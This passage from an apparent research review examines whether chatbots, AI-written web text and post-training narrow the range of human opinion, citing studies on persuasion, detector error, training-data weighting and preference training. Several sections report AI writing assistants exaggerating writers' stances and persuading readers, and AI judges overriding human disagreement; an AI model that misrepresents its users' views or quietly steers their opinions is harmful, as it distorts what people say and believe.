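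About 44% of participants said that these conversations had changed their views, and the average change was 0.94 points on a 0–10 scale for general political questions and 1.30 for questions about AI. But the spread of opinions, measured by standard deviation, rose by 0.10 to 0.11 points rather than shrinking. That rise was not significantly larger than the change in the control group (p = 0.07), so the safest reading is that the chatbots had no clear effect on spread.

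Conversation between people did narrow opinion on the same proposals. Hewitt and colleagues compared their results with four earlier deliberative polls, in which a random sample of citizens reads balanced material, discusses it in small groups and questions experts. In those polls, the standard deviation of opinion fell by 0.13 and the gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points, whereas the gap barely changed (+0.03) after the AI conversations.

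This is the best direct evidence on spread, and it counts against the idea that every chat makes people more alike, though it doesn't rule out a slow effect. The six models influenced people in much the same way, with no significant difference between them after correction for multiple tests. If that shared influence is even slightly slanted, separate conversations could add up to the kind of common pull that Tsirtsis and colleagues simulate.

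A change in the spread of opinion can also mislead when a study's participants don't represent the public. In *Just the Facts* (2026), people who believed a conspiracy theory talked to an AI that argued against it. In the main condition of the 1,290-person study, the standard deviation of their belief rose from 15.6 to 24.6 points, because everyone had to start in the upper half of the scale and some then changed their minds. Across the whole population, the same conversations would bring believers closer to people who had never believed.

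#### When AI joins a group

AI can make opinions within a group more alike or more varied. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) had people reflect on a policy before discussing it together. The gap between a group's two most extreme opinions shrank by 0.37 points in the control condition, by 0.45 after a fixed reflection exercise and by 0.56 after reflection guided by an AI. Most of the narrowing therefore happened even without AI, and the AI did not change the direction in which opinions moved.

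By contrast, *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) reports that a bot brought more arguments into a discussion, even when participants knew it was an AI. The bot did not make participants feel they had more opportunity to take part.

A chatbot that disagrees with people can move their opinions apart as well as together. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), 83 people discussed a topic with a chatbot that was balanced, always agreed or always disagreed. The disagreeing chatbot changed the opinions of 16 out of 27 people, compared with 9 out of 29 for the balanced one and 9 out of 27 for the agreeing one. Supporters and opponents were almost equally common at the start, so a chatbot that contradicts everyone pushes people in both directions. The sample is very small, but the result suggests that a chatbot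 can strongly influence people without narrowing the range of opinion.

#### Paragraphs that sound alike and more extreme

Developers train AI on what people publish, which may differ from what those people think. There is stronger evidence of narrowing in what people publish than in what they think, although some of that evidence is not about the opinions expressed.

In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked 1,501 British adults to write paragraphs on political proposals. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote another version based on the writer's numerical rating, bullet points or full paragraph. Writers could edit this version until it reflected their view, but they edited it only 23% of the time, mostly with small changes. They preferred it to their own paragraph 63% of the time.

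More than 10,000 readers then rated the paragraphs on 29 attributes without knowing that AI had written any of them. The AI-assisted paragraphs were more alike on 22 of the 29. For example, writers who had seemed unsure seemed much more confident with AI assistance, while those who had already seemed confident came across about the same.

With AI, however, writers' political stances seemed 4.5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale. A model trained on these paragraphs might therefore learn from a population that sounds more uniform in tone but more opinionated than the real one. Telling the AI to preserve the writer's stance did not significantly reduce the exaggeration. Choosing the most faithful of several drafts cut it by about half, but writers then liked the AI's text less.

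Abdulhai and colleagues found the opposite change in stance, with heavy AI users writing more neutral essays. The results may differ because the two studies used AI differently. Röttger and colleagues always gave the model the writer's position, and the model made it sound stronger. Participants in the essay study could ask a chatbot to answer the question for them, and a chatbot that isn't given a position may well present both sides.

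Abdulhai and colleagues also compared revisions by people and by models, using the 86 student essays from 2021. They placed each essay on a map where texts with similar meanings lie close together. When the students revised their own essays after expert feedback, the essays moved a short way in various directions. When models from three companies revised them with the same feedback, the essays moved much further and in largely the same direction, into a region that no human essay had occupied. The narrowing also goes beyond wording in *Argument Collapse* (2026), which measures variety in arguments, supporting reasons and structure, and concludes that language models make long-form public debate less varied.

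Such texts also affect the people who read them, which the simulations by Tsirtsis and colleagues had to assume. In a follow-up experiment with 7,996 readers, Röttger and colleagues found that AI-written paragraphs moved readers' opinions 1.41 points further on a 100-point scale than human-written ones. This advantage was largest, at 2.87 points, for the paragraphs that most misrepresented their writers, and was not significant for those that misrepresented them least.

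None of these studies followed people for long. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) reports that conversations with language models shift people's values towards personal concerns, but only temporarily. A temporary shift can still affect the training data if the person publishes something before the shift fades.

### The step nobody has observed

Researchers have observed most steps of the loop separately. Models slant the text they edit, writers accept the edits, readers find them persuasive, and slanted assistants change their users' stated attitudes. AI-assisted text also reaches places where developers collect data. Researchers have not observed the remaining step, in which a developer trains a new model on these people's writing and that model offers a narrower range of opinion as a result.

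Simulations predict that the loop would lock a population into one view. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) simulated 100 authors who share a writing assistant. Diversity of language fell faster, and settled at a lower level, when the assistant kept learning from the authors' latest texts. Giving each author a personal assistant reduced the loss. Final diversity rose from about 0.057 to 0.171 as updates drew more on each author's own writing and less on everyone's.

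Qiu and colleagues are less hopeful about personalization, because it may only replace one large echo chamber with many small ones. By their own threshold, though, a small chamber is harder to lock into one view. With one person and one AI, lock-in requires λ1λ2 > 1, so at least one of them must give the other's confidence more than full weight.

WildChat is the only real-world evidence here that bears on retraining, but it can't be used to separate the effect of new training data from the effects of other changes in a new model version. *Narrowing the Horizon*, published in September 2026, still describes the feedback loop as something the evidence suggests.

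A direct test would need two versions of the same model, identical except that one had also learned from recent text by the model's users. The developer could compare the range of opinions in each version's answers, then assign users to the versions at random and follow what they write. Qiu and colleagues also think AI companies are best placed to run randomised tests on their own chatbots. Outside researchers could use a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers to test whether narrower answers narrow users' views, but not whether those users' writing then narrows the next model, because only the developer can vary what the model learns from.

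## Do texts from before chatbots keep enough weight in training?

Text from before ChatGPT can make up a large share of training for decades on questions people were already arguing about then, as long as developers keep it and repeat it often enough. It has almost no weight on newer questions, because it hardly mentions them. Where people have since changed their minds, it pulls a model towards opinions many of them no longer hold.

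### How much text exists, how much a model reads and what it answers

Suppose 10 trillion tokens of text survive from before chatbots, and the web adds 2 trillion AI-influenced tokens every year. Both figures are invented for illustration. If a developer trains on everything once, old text makes up half of the training data after five years. If the developer trains on the old text four times and the new text once, the old text makes up 80%.

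| Years of new text | Share of old text, read once | Share of old text, read four times | Readings needed for an 80% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 80% | 4 |
| 10 | 33% | 67% | 8 |
| 20 | 20% | 50% | 16 |

A developer who wants the old text to keep a constant share of training must therefore keep increasing the number of times it is repeated. But a model learns less from text it has already seen, so 16 readings would probably give the old text much less than 16 times the influence. Whether the old text needs a constant share at all depends largely on whether the models' errors are random or slanted.

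Repeating the old text also takes more computing time. Training on it four times and on five years of new text once would use 50 trillion tokens, more than three times what Meta used for Llama 3. A developer with enough computing time for only 15 trillion tokens would have to leave out 7 of the 10 trillion new tokens to keep old text at 80%.

Even if old text makes up 80% of the training tokens, it may have little effect on a particular answer. Suppose the old text contains 10 billion tokens about the death penalty but only 10 million about computers that write pupils' essays, and people now write a billion tokens a year about each. After five years, if training uses the old text four times and the new text once, the old text supplies 89% of the training tokens about the death penalty and 0.8% of those about computers that write pupils' essays. Post-training can then change how much the old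 and new text each influence the model's answers.

### How much of the web is AI-written?

The 2 trillion tokens a year stand in for a quantity that researchers have tried to measure. In the broadest recent attempt, *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) sampled 5.1 million pages in all languages from Common Crawl. Common Crawl is a nonprofit archive that regularly copies the public web and supplies much of the text in training sets. The sample runs from January 2019 to August 2026 and includes only pages with at least 500 characters of main text.

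An estimated 24% of such pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

Any crawl includes old pages as well as new ones, so the share of AI text is higher among new writing than in the crawl as a whole. For *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) took the earliest Internet Archive copy of each English page they sampled. They classified about 35% of the pages that appeared in mid-2025 as AI-generated or AI-assisted. The marketing firm Graphite estimated a higher share. According to Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026), Graphite found that mainly AI-generated pieces reached 48% within two years of ChatGPT's release and have stayed near half since early 2025. Graphite counted only English articles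 and listicles, a narrower range of writing than the academic studies cover.

AI text is also unevenly spread. Visokay and colleagues estimate that it appears on 33% of English-only pages and 17% of pages with no English. They also ranked websites by how many well-linked sites link to them. In the top tier, which holds platforms and institutions such as Wikimedia and Harvard, 12% of pages contain AI text, compared with 27% in the bottom tier. The two lowest tiers account for almost four fifths of the increase since 2021.

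A developer could avoid some AI text by favouring well-linked sites, but this would also reduce the weight of what small organisations write about themselves, which is found in the least-linked tiers too. The study's examples include a lodge in Florida, a city council in Zurich and a Swedish rabbit breeder.

#### Newspapers, journals and Wikipedia

Edited publications seem to contain less AI text than the web as a whole, although the dates and methods differ too much for a close comparison. Visokay and colleagues cite an audit by Russell and colleagues of 186,000 articles from 1,500 American newspapers in the summer of 2025. It found AI use in about 9%, mostly at small local outlets. *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (2025) estimates that 12% of 2024 journal articles show signs of a language model. Other estimates it surveys go as high as 22%, for computer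 science preprints.

In *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025) used word counts instead of detectors to estimate the share of Wikipedia text rewritten by LLMs. They had GPT-4o-mini revise older articles and noted which words became more common, such as "crucial" and "additionally". They then measured how much more often real articles used those words. If a full rewrite doubles a word's frequency, and real articles now use it 1% more often than the earlier trend predicts, a model has probably rewritten about 1% of the text.

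Their estimate is about 1% in some subject categories. It varies with the choice of words, and the data end in January 2025. Most of the articles are also older than ChatGPT, so the figure is weak evidence about new ones. Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia* explains that chatbots often cite sources that do not contain the claims attributed to them, which gives Wikipedia's editors a reason to remove AI text regardless of its effect on diversity.

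Conversation is the largest gap in these measurements for studying opinion. Common Crawl misses most major social media platforms, and detectors are unreliable on very short texts. Visokay and colleagues therefore warn that their estimates don't apply to social platforms, where people do much of their arguing.

### Why the counts disagree

The Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) used the same archive and detector as Visokay and colleagues, on pages collected only a month earlier. It found signs of AI authorship on 10% of English pages, less than a third of Visokay and colleagues' estimate for English.

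| Type of site | Bestvater and colleagues, English pages, 2026 | Visokay and colleagues, all languages, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| .com | 9.4% | 29.5% |
| .org | 4.6% | 14.6% |
| .edu | 1.0% | 6.1% |
| .gov | 0.8% | 5.8% |

The two studies agree on which sites contain the most AI text but not on how much there is.

Part of the difference comes from detector error. Suppose a detector flags a share F of all pages, catches a share s of those with AI text and wrongly flags a share e of the human ones. Then

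true share = (F − e) / (s − e)

The main detector in both studies is Open Pangram, which was trained on labelled examples to distinguish human, AI-edited and AI-generated text. In Visokay and colleagues' setup, it wrongly flagged 4.5% of English-only pages from before 2022. On benchmark texts outside its training data, it detected about 72.5% of fully AI-generated English. With these rates, a flagged share of 27% means a true share of (27 − 4.5) / (72.5 − 4.5), or about 33%. Visokay and colleagues apply the same principle with a more elaborate statistical model that lets the error rates vary with language, length and type of site.

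Pew reports the flagged share without this correction. It also set a stricter threshold, at which the detector flagged only about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT. Correcting Pew's 10% with that false positive rate and the same 72.5% detection rate gives about 13%. A stricter threshold also catches less AI text, so the corrected share should be higher, but the detector would have to miss more than two thirds of AI text for the share to reach 33%. Some of the remaining difference may come from the choice of pages, since Visokay and colleagues leave out the 42% with too little main text.

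The official margin of error on the 24% figure, 22.9% to 24.4%, therefore understates the uncertainty. The detector's catch rate for English ranged from 66% to 100% across benchmarks. In the example with 27% flagged, that range alone would put the true share anywhere from 24% to 37%. For other languages, the catch rate is only 36% and comes from a single benchmark. If the detector's catch rate on real pages is twice that, the estimate of 17% roughly halves.

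A second detector, Binoculars, was meant to provide an independent check on English pages by measuring how predictable a text is to a language model. But in the fitted statistical model, it separates AI pages from human ones hardly better than chance, so the estimates rest mainly on Open Pangram. The rising trend and the ranking of sites are much better established than the level of AI text.

### What a detector can't find

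Both kinds of detector look at wording, so they miss an argument that someone has taken from a chatbot and restated in their own words. They can often detect a text that a model mostly wrote. One benchmark contains 258 essays and scientific texts that people wrote with current models, which typically supplied about three quarters of the words. Open Pangram flagged 94% of these texts, and Binoculars flagged 34%.

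Detectors can also flag text whose opinions are independent, such as a page in which a farmer wrote down her own views and had a chatbot translate them. The share of the web that has lost its independence could therefore be above or below 24%.

AI pages may differ from other pages in substance as well as wording. Dolezal and colleagues found that AI pages were 33% more similar to one another in meaning than other pages, and scored about twice as high for positive sentiment. The positive tone is consistent with the slant that Tsirtsis and colleagues found when models edited contested posts. But the comparison didn't control for subject. If publishers use AI mainly for product pages and travel advice, those pages would be positive and similar whoever wrote them. The similarity scores were very low in both groups, at 0.070 for AI pages and 0.053 for other pages, on a scale where identical texts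 score 1.

A developer might still run a detector over new pages and discard those it flags. If 33 of 100 English-only pages contained AI text, Open Pangram would miss about nine of them and wrongly remove three human ones. Pages with AI text would then make up 12% of the remainder, a useful drop from 33%. The detector does worse on pages that combine English with another language. It wrongly flagged 28.5% of such pages from before 2022, perhaps because it reacts to the templates of certain sites, so a developer who relied on it would discard a lot of human writing.

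#### Dates are more reliable

Snapshots from before chatbots contain almost no detectable AI writing, so they hardly need to be screened with a detector. Visokay and colleagues ran Pangram 4, a newer commercial detector, on 20,100 random pages from snapshots made between 2019 and 2021, and it flagged two.

But a developer must keep the old snapshots to benefit from this. According to the methodology of Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, only 10–15% of pages state a publication date in their code. An undated page in a 2026 crawl might be fifteen years old or a week old. If it also appears in a 2021 snapshot, that version must predate ChatGPT. A developer who uses only the latest crawl may have no evidence of the page's age.

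### What developers disclose

You can't tell from an archive, even a complete one, how much weight a developer gives it. A page that has been online since 2019 may appear in dozens of the 71 Common Crawl snapshots made since then, while a page from July 2026 can appear in only one or two. Developers who pool the snapshots therefore repeat old pages and unintentionally give them more weight. If they remove duplicates, as is common, old pages lose that extra weight.

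A developer can also repeat a source on purpose, which can give a small source several times the weight that its size would. According to OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3, Wikipedia supplied less than 1% of the tokens collected but 3% of the training mixture, because OpenAI trained the model on it about 3.4 times over. OpenAI used less than half of the much larger web crawl.

Older texts can also lose weight as training sets grow. Schaeffer and colleagues report that Meta trained Llama 1 on 1.4 trillion tokens, Llama 2 on 2 trillion and Llama 3 on 15 trillion. If a company kept every token of a 1.4-trillion-token corpus and used each once in a 15-trillion-token training run, that corpus would make up about 9% of the training data.

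Closed developers don't publish comparable mixtures for their current models, so nobody outside OpenAI, Anthropic or Google knows what share of their training text predates chatbots, or how often they repeat it. Some open developers disclose more. For example, the Allen Institute for AI releases the training data for its OLMo models, so outsiders can count how much of it predates chatbots.

Even a disclosed crawl date is less informative when a language model has rewritten the text. Nemotron-CC, an open dataset from Nvidia, contains about 4.4 trillion tokens of crawled text and another 1.9 trillion that language models wrote from web pages. A page from 2015 may enter such a dataset in the words of a 2024 model. One model reversed a student's conclusion about self-driving cars while fixing the grammar. If a model makes a similar change to the 2015 page, the rewritten text no longer contains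 the page's original opinion.

#### Filters that prefer the typical

Most developers also filter text for quality, which can unintentionally change the weight of unusual writing. Le tested this on the word-trigram models trained on Darwin. In chains without fresh text, discarding half of the output at random left 20% of the rare words after 12 generations, as many as with no filter. When Le kept the sentences to which a model trained on separate human text assigned the highest probability, only 2% of the rare words survived. Keeping sentences whose word sequences matched human text left 3%.

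The same thing happened in OPT-125m, the small pretrained model. Keeping the half of its output to which it assigned the highest probability left 5% of the rare words after ten generations, while keeping a random half left 57%. In the trigram models, a filter that favoured rare words kept more of them (56%), but it also kept the errors around them, and the models predicted human text even worse than without a filter.

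These filters sorted the models' own output, not human archives. A filter that scores old text higher for resembling a standard source would probably score dialect, unusual arguments and unfashionable opinions lower, but Le's experiments don't test that.

### Whose views does the archive hold?

If a developer repeats the old text often, filters it lightly and doesn't rewrite it, the model learns the opinions of people who wrote for the public web. Those people were never a representative sample of humanity.

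Language is the easiest imbalance to measure. In the January 2019 snapshot, the first in Visokay and colleagues' sample, 39% of pages were only in English and another 24% combined English with a second language. English appeared on almost two thirds of pages, though only about one person in five speaks it.

Crawlers also can't reach text inside apps or behind logins, and some sites block them. Pew Research Center notes that Common Crawl probably under-represents sites with paywalls too. Subscription newspapers and members' forums may therefore have much less weight in training than they have in public debate, while a company with thousands of open product pages has a lot. When a site starts to block crawlers, its older pages may remain in earlier snapshots, but its new ones will be missing.

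The archive also represents people in proportion to how many pages they wrote. Someone who wrote 500 blog posts against nuclear power has 500 times the presence of someone who wrote one in favour, and a person who argued only in conversation has none. Repeating the archive four times preserves these proportions. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the loss of rare data can harm marginalised groups most. Keeping the archive does little to protect groups that hardly appear in it.

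### When the world changes after the text was written

So far, the old text has had a single, fixed target to match. Le also studied what happens when the world changes, and found that a model can become outdated by missing what is new or by repeating what is no longer true.

#### New words are mostly missing

In one experiment, a window of 3,000 consecutive sentences represented the world and slid through Darwin's book and *Moby-Dick*. The trigram models again learned from a mixture of fresh and generated sentences. This time, Le measured coverage of the current window's rare words, compared with a training text drawn entirely from that window.

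With 30% fresh text, this coverage was 81% when the window stayed the same and 70% when an entirely new window replaced it every generation. To reach 80%, the developer would need about 30% fresh text in the first case and 45% in the second. Full replacement required more fresh text because 56% of the current window's rare words had not appeared in the previous one, so a model could not have copied them.

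Text that changed over time did little other harm. In the OPT-125m experiment on research abstracts, replacing all the abstracts in every generation hardly affected how well the model predicted rare words, even though all the abstracts were newer than its pretraining data. New text mostly adds to earlier text and rarely contradicts it.

Public debate also raises new questions. Almost everything a model can learn about chatbots in schools, for example, was written by people who already had access to chatbots, so texts from before chatbots help least on the topics where independent text is scarcest.

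#### Old facts become wrong answers

To study contradiction, Le invented 2,000 people, each living in one of 50 cities. Fresh text stated where they currently lived. Between generations, each person moved to another city with a fixed probability. Le trained OPT-125m on a mixture of fresh text and the previous model's output, then asked it where each person lived. An answer counted as outdated if it named a city where the person used to live.

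Some chains restarted from the original pretrained weights in every generation, while others continued from the previous model's weights. The table gives the results with 30% fresh text, averaged over generations 6 to 10 and three runs.

| People who move per generation | Restarted models: correct | Restarted models: outdated | Inherited weights: correct | Inherited weights: outdated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
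| 0% | 19% | 0% | 65% | 0% |
| 10% | 18% | 3% | 50% | 8% |
| 20% | 15% | 5% | 40% | 14% |
| 40% | 12% | 8% | 28% | 21% |

When 40% of people moved in each generation, restarted models gave outdated answers 8% of the time, compared with 21% for models that inherited weights. A model trained only on fresh text gave outdated answers at most 3% of the time and was right about 53% of the time.

Models that inherited weights gave more outdated answers, but also more correct ones. Among the answers that had been true at some point, 43% were outdated with inherited weights and 40% with restarted ones. At the slower rates of change, the two designs are again within a point or two of each other. Inheriting weights mainly made the models retain more information, and the extra information was about as outdated as the rest.

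Le describes the restarted models with a short formula. Let q be the share of facts a model has right, φ the chance that fresh text supplies a fact, σ the chance that copying preserves it and u the chance that it changes. Then

next q = φ + (1 − φ) × σ × (1 − u) × q

With φ = 0.3 and σ = 0.9, for example, the share settles at 81% if nothing changes and at 48% if u = 0.4. Le estimated φ and σ from the chains in which nobody moved. With those estimates, the formula predicted accuracy in the changing worlds to within about two percentage points on average for people who appeared in the text a few times per generation. It did not work for models with inherited weights or for the people mentioned most often.

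The experiment is small and artificial. Every fact had the same form and was equally likely to change. The chains also discarded old text after each generation, so the outdated answers came from copying between models, not from an archive.

An archive would also bring outdated facts into training more directly, even if no model had influenced its text. Suppose a developer accumulates ten equal batches of text by people, each entirely accurate when written. If 10% of facts change between one batch and the next, about 65% of the statements in the pool are still true when the last batch is added. If 40% change, only about 25% are.

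### Opinions that people have since abandoned

Old texts become outdated about how common an opinion is, but the opinion itself doesn't become false in the way that an address does. Someone who opposed same-sex marriage in 1996 may still oppose it, and a model that describes the range of American opinion should include that view.

In Gallup's polls, Americans' support for legal same-sex marriage rose from 27% in 1996 to about 70% in the early 2020s. If half of a model's training text on the subject reflected the first figure and half the second, a model that reproduced this mixture faithfully would express support about 48% of the time. If four fifths of the text came from the earlier period, it would express support about 36% of the time. The real gap from current opinion is probably smaller, because little of the web dates from 1996 and most text from before chatbots comes from years when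 support was between these figures. People who write online also differ from those who answer polls.

This model would look more diverse than the public, because a measure that rewards an even spread would score its 48 to 52 split higher than the public's 70 to 30. A developer who checked only whether diversity had fallen since 2022 might be satisfied with a model that greatly overrepresented a declining view. Giving old text more weight can therefore help preserve the past diversity of opinion while making the model represent current diversity less accurately.

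Labelling each training text with its year could help. A model might then learn that support had risen and answer for the right period when asked what Americans think today. The labels are less certain to help when the model drafts a post or suggests an argument, because such requests seldom mention a year and the model may fall back on whatever mixture it learned.

Text from before 2023 can't show why opinion has changed since then. Suppose 40% of old posts support nuclear power and 55% of new ones do. People may have changed their minds because of the climate or the price of gas. Slanted assistants may have persuaded them, or only reworded their posts. The old posts are the same in every case. Giving them more weight pulls the model back towards 40%, which would correct a slant from assistants but would also override a genuine change of mind. To tell which happened, a developer would need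 to know what people think now when no model has influenced them.

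## Does post-training keep the range of opinion in the corpus?

Post-training usually narrows the range of a model's answers, sometimes drastically, even when the pretraining corpus is diverse. After pretraining, a model can give many answers to a contested question, each about as often as people wrote it. Post-training then makes some of those answers much more likely than others. A developer could take 80% of the pretraining tokens from texts written before chatbots and still release a model that almost always expresses the same opinion on a given question.

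### How 60/40 becomes 100/0

Suppose 60% of the posts in a corpus support nuclear power and 40% oppose it, and the people who rate the model's answers are split the same way. A simple form of preference training works like this:

1. The model writes two answers to a question, one for nuclear power and one against.
2. A rater chooses the better answer. In this example, raters always choose the one they agree with.
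3. From many such choices, the developer trains a reward model, which predicts how much raters will approve of an answer.
4. The developer adjusts the original model so that its answers get higher predicted approval.

A common variant, direct preference optimization (DPO), skips the reward model and trains on the pairs directly, but it aims at the same result.

If the model supports nuclear power with probability p, the share of raters who agree with its answer is on average

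approval = 0.6p + 0.4(1 − p) = 0.4 + 0.2p

If 60% of people support nuclear power, 40% oppose it, and each person approves only of answers that match their own view, a model that reproduces this split gets 52% approval. Always supporting nuclear power gets 60%, the highest possible score, so a model optimised for approval alone will always give that answer.

Unlike preference training, which favours the majority side, pretraining favours matching the split in opinion. It scores the model by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what people wrote. If 60% of people write one opinion and 40% write the other, and the model gives the first opinion probability p, its average score is 0.6 log p + 0.4 log(1 − p), which is highest at p = 0.6.

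Developers usually limit this effect with a penalty for moving away from the pretrained model. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) set out the standard formula in *Verbalized Sampling*, where β is the strength of the penalty. For two answers, it reduces to

new odds = old odds × (approval odds)^(1/β)

In the example, both the old odds and the approval odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5. The table also shows a view that 2% of posts and 2% of raters support.

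| Penalty β | Share of a 40% view after training | Share of a 2% view after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 0.04% |
| 0.5 | 23% | 0.00085% |
| 0.1 | 1.1% | practically 0 |
| No penalty | 0 | 0 |

Even with a strong penalty, the rare view almost disappears. Real raters also judge clarity and accuracy, and a model can avoid choosing a view by presenting both sides, so these figures show the direction of the effect but not its size.

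### Raters and filters that favour typical text

Raters can narrow the range of opinion even if they set their own views aside. Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers with equal correctness scores from HelpSteer, a dataset of human ratings, and measured each answer's probability under two pretrained models. Raters tended to find the more probable answer more helpful, with an estimated weight on probability of 0.57 for one model and 0.65 for the other.

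If that weight is α, preference training raises each answer's original probability to the power 1 + α/β. With α = 0.57 and β = 0.1, a 60/40 split becomes about 94/6, even though raters consider both answers equally correct. This is only an illustration, because the study used per-token probability and HelpSteer's own rating scale. Probable text may also be easier to read, so some of the preference could reflect quality. Collecting more ratings would not remove this bias. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out that even a perfectly estimated reward can preserve it.

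A developer who keeps selecting typical text can make a model's output less varied. In Le's filter experiments with OPT-125m, repeatedly keeping only the most probable half of the output removed nearly all the rare words. It also made the models' own writing repetitive, with 267 distinct three-word sequences per 1,000 words, compared with 940 when Le kept a random half.

Rare words lower the probability of the passages they appear in, so a filter that keeps probable passages removes rare words without targeting them. Le compares this to conformist copying in the study of cultural evolution, where learners copy common behaviour more often than its frequency alone would predict. The same could happen to opinions. Suppose 2% of texts express some view, and each round of filtering keeps half of all texts but only a quarter of the texts expressing that view. The view's share halves every round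 and is about 0.002% after ten.

The result depends on the model. In Le's word-trigram models, the same filter kept a slightly larger share of rare words than random selection (24% against 20%). Le's explanation is that transformers, the type of network behind OPT-125m and today's chatbots, separate likely from unlikely lines more sharply. Le didn't test filters based on a reward model, so the experiment is evidence about selection for typical text, not about preference training as a whole.

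### What Olmo 3 lost at each stage

Outsiders can't compare most commercial models' answers before and after post-training. But the Allen Institute for AI publishes intermediate versions of its Olmo 3 models, and Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) used them in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* to measure how much diversity was lost at each stage. They tested the 7-billion-parameter versions on 15 tasks, generated 16 answers to each prompt and measured how much the answers differed in meaning.

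The Think and Instruct versions were trained on example answers, then with DPO, then with reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that pass a check. RL-Zero went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. The table shows the average change at each stage as a percentage of the pretrained model's diversity.

| Version | Example answers | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
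|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

On PRISM, a set of prompts that includes contested topics, Think lost 78% of its diversity. Varied wording hid much of the narrowing. In stories, Think used a far more varied vocabulary than the pretrained model, but the distance in meaning between stories fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

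Think lost most of its diversity while learning from example answers, before any preference training. Two models had written all of its roughly 2.3 million examples, so the loss is consistent with the logarithmic score, which makes a model match the range of its examples. Instruct started from Think's first stage and then learned from a broader set, which restored a median of 40% of the lost diversity. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study by Liu in which learning from example answers preserved diversity and DPO reduced it. The breadth of the examples may explain the difference.

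Post-training data can have a large influence for its size. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Hamilton and Mimno) traces one open model's habit of writing about a lighthouse and a character called Elias to 3,053 stories in its post-training data. Olmo 3 was pretrained on about 6 trillion tokens, but its much smaller post-training sets largely determined how varied its answers were.

These measurements do not show which opinions disappeared. If all 16 answers presented the same two sides of an argument, they would score as nearly identical, although every reader would see both views. Karouzos and colleagues acknowledge that they measured variation in the text, not the range of perspectives. On PRISM, Think's answers still contradicted one another, which could mean that several opinions survived or the model was incoherent. Instruct's answers contradicted one another less, so its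 range of positions probably narrowed too.

### Do different companies' models give the same answers?

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) found in *Artificial Hivemind* that models from different companies give similar responses. This matters because the public could still encounter a wide range of opinion if each company's model settled on a different one. The researchers gave 25 models 100 open-ended prompts from WildChat, a dataset of chatbot conversations, and collected 50 responses per prompt from each model. They then measured how similar the responses were in meaning, on a scale where 1 means identical.

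Responses from a single model had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.81 with OpenAI's GPT-4o and 0.82 with a model from Alibaba's Qwen family. Two Qwen models produced the same motto for a social media page, word for word.

These scores look less alarming when compared with those for responses that express different ideas in answer to the same prompt. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) reports a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72 for such responses, with 20–32% of pairs above 0.8. Responses to unrelated prompts score only about 0.11, but they share neither a topic nor a format. Much of the similarity therefore comes from answering the same question. This doesn't explain all of it, since pairs in *Artificial Hivemind* exceeded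 0.8 two to three times as often as the pairs expressing different ideas.

Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for a metaphor about time. About 80% of the 750 responses compared time to a river. People have used that metaphor since antiquity, so the models might be copying a human habit. Neither study compared the models with people answering the same prompts, so we can't tell how much variety the models lost.

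Many of the prompts were also creative rather than political. On contested opinions, the best evidence that different companies' models are similar is still Tsirtsis and colleagues' finding that model families slant their edits in largely the same direction.

### AI judges, and raters who ask an AI

In parts of post-training, AI models literally replace human sources. A developer may keep every human text for pretraining but have models write the example answers and judge which answer is better. QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 wrote the examples for Olmo 3 Think. The examples for Olmo 3 Instruct include answers from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1, and GPT models judged some of its preference pairs.

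An AI judge can erase disagreement before preference training begins. Suppose an AI judge replaces the raters, who split 60/40, and chooses the answer in favour of nuclear power 99% of the time. With β = 1, the trained model supports nuclear power 99.3% of the time, compared with 69% when people did the rating. The judge's choices would look like overwhelming approval, although they all come from a single source.

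Jiang and colleagues compared reward models and AI judges with 31,250 human ratings, 25 for each item. Both matched the human ratings less well when people disagreed, even if the answers were of similar overall quality. AI feedback is therefore less reliable on questions that divide people, where keeping a range of opinion matters most.

Hiring human raters doesn't solve this problem if they consult a chatbot. If half of the 60/40 raters copy an assistant that always favours nuclear power, 80% of the ratings favour it. With β = 1, the trained model then supports nuclear power 86% of the time instead of 69%.

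It is unclear how often raters use AI. Schaeffer and colleagues collected answers to three prompts from online workers, but did not use them because they suspected that AI had written most of them. That small pilot involved writing, not rating, and the researchers did not report a measured rate of AI use. AI use is even harder to detect in ratings, because a click on "A" or "B" leaves no wording to analyse.

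### Training a model to match the split

*Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) trains models to reproduce a range of answers instead of choosing the best one. Its dataset contains more than 90 tasks with varied answers, including survey responses and individual preferences. Each training example describes a task and then lists several answers in random order. The model learns to predict those answers under the same logarithmic score used in pretraining, so it scores best by giving each answer a probability equal to its actual share.

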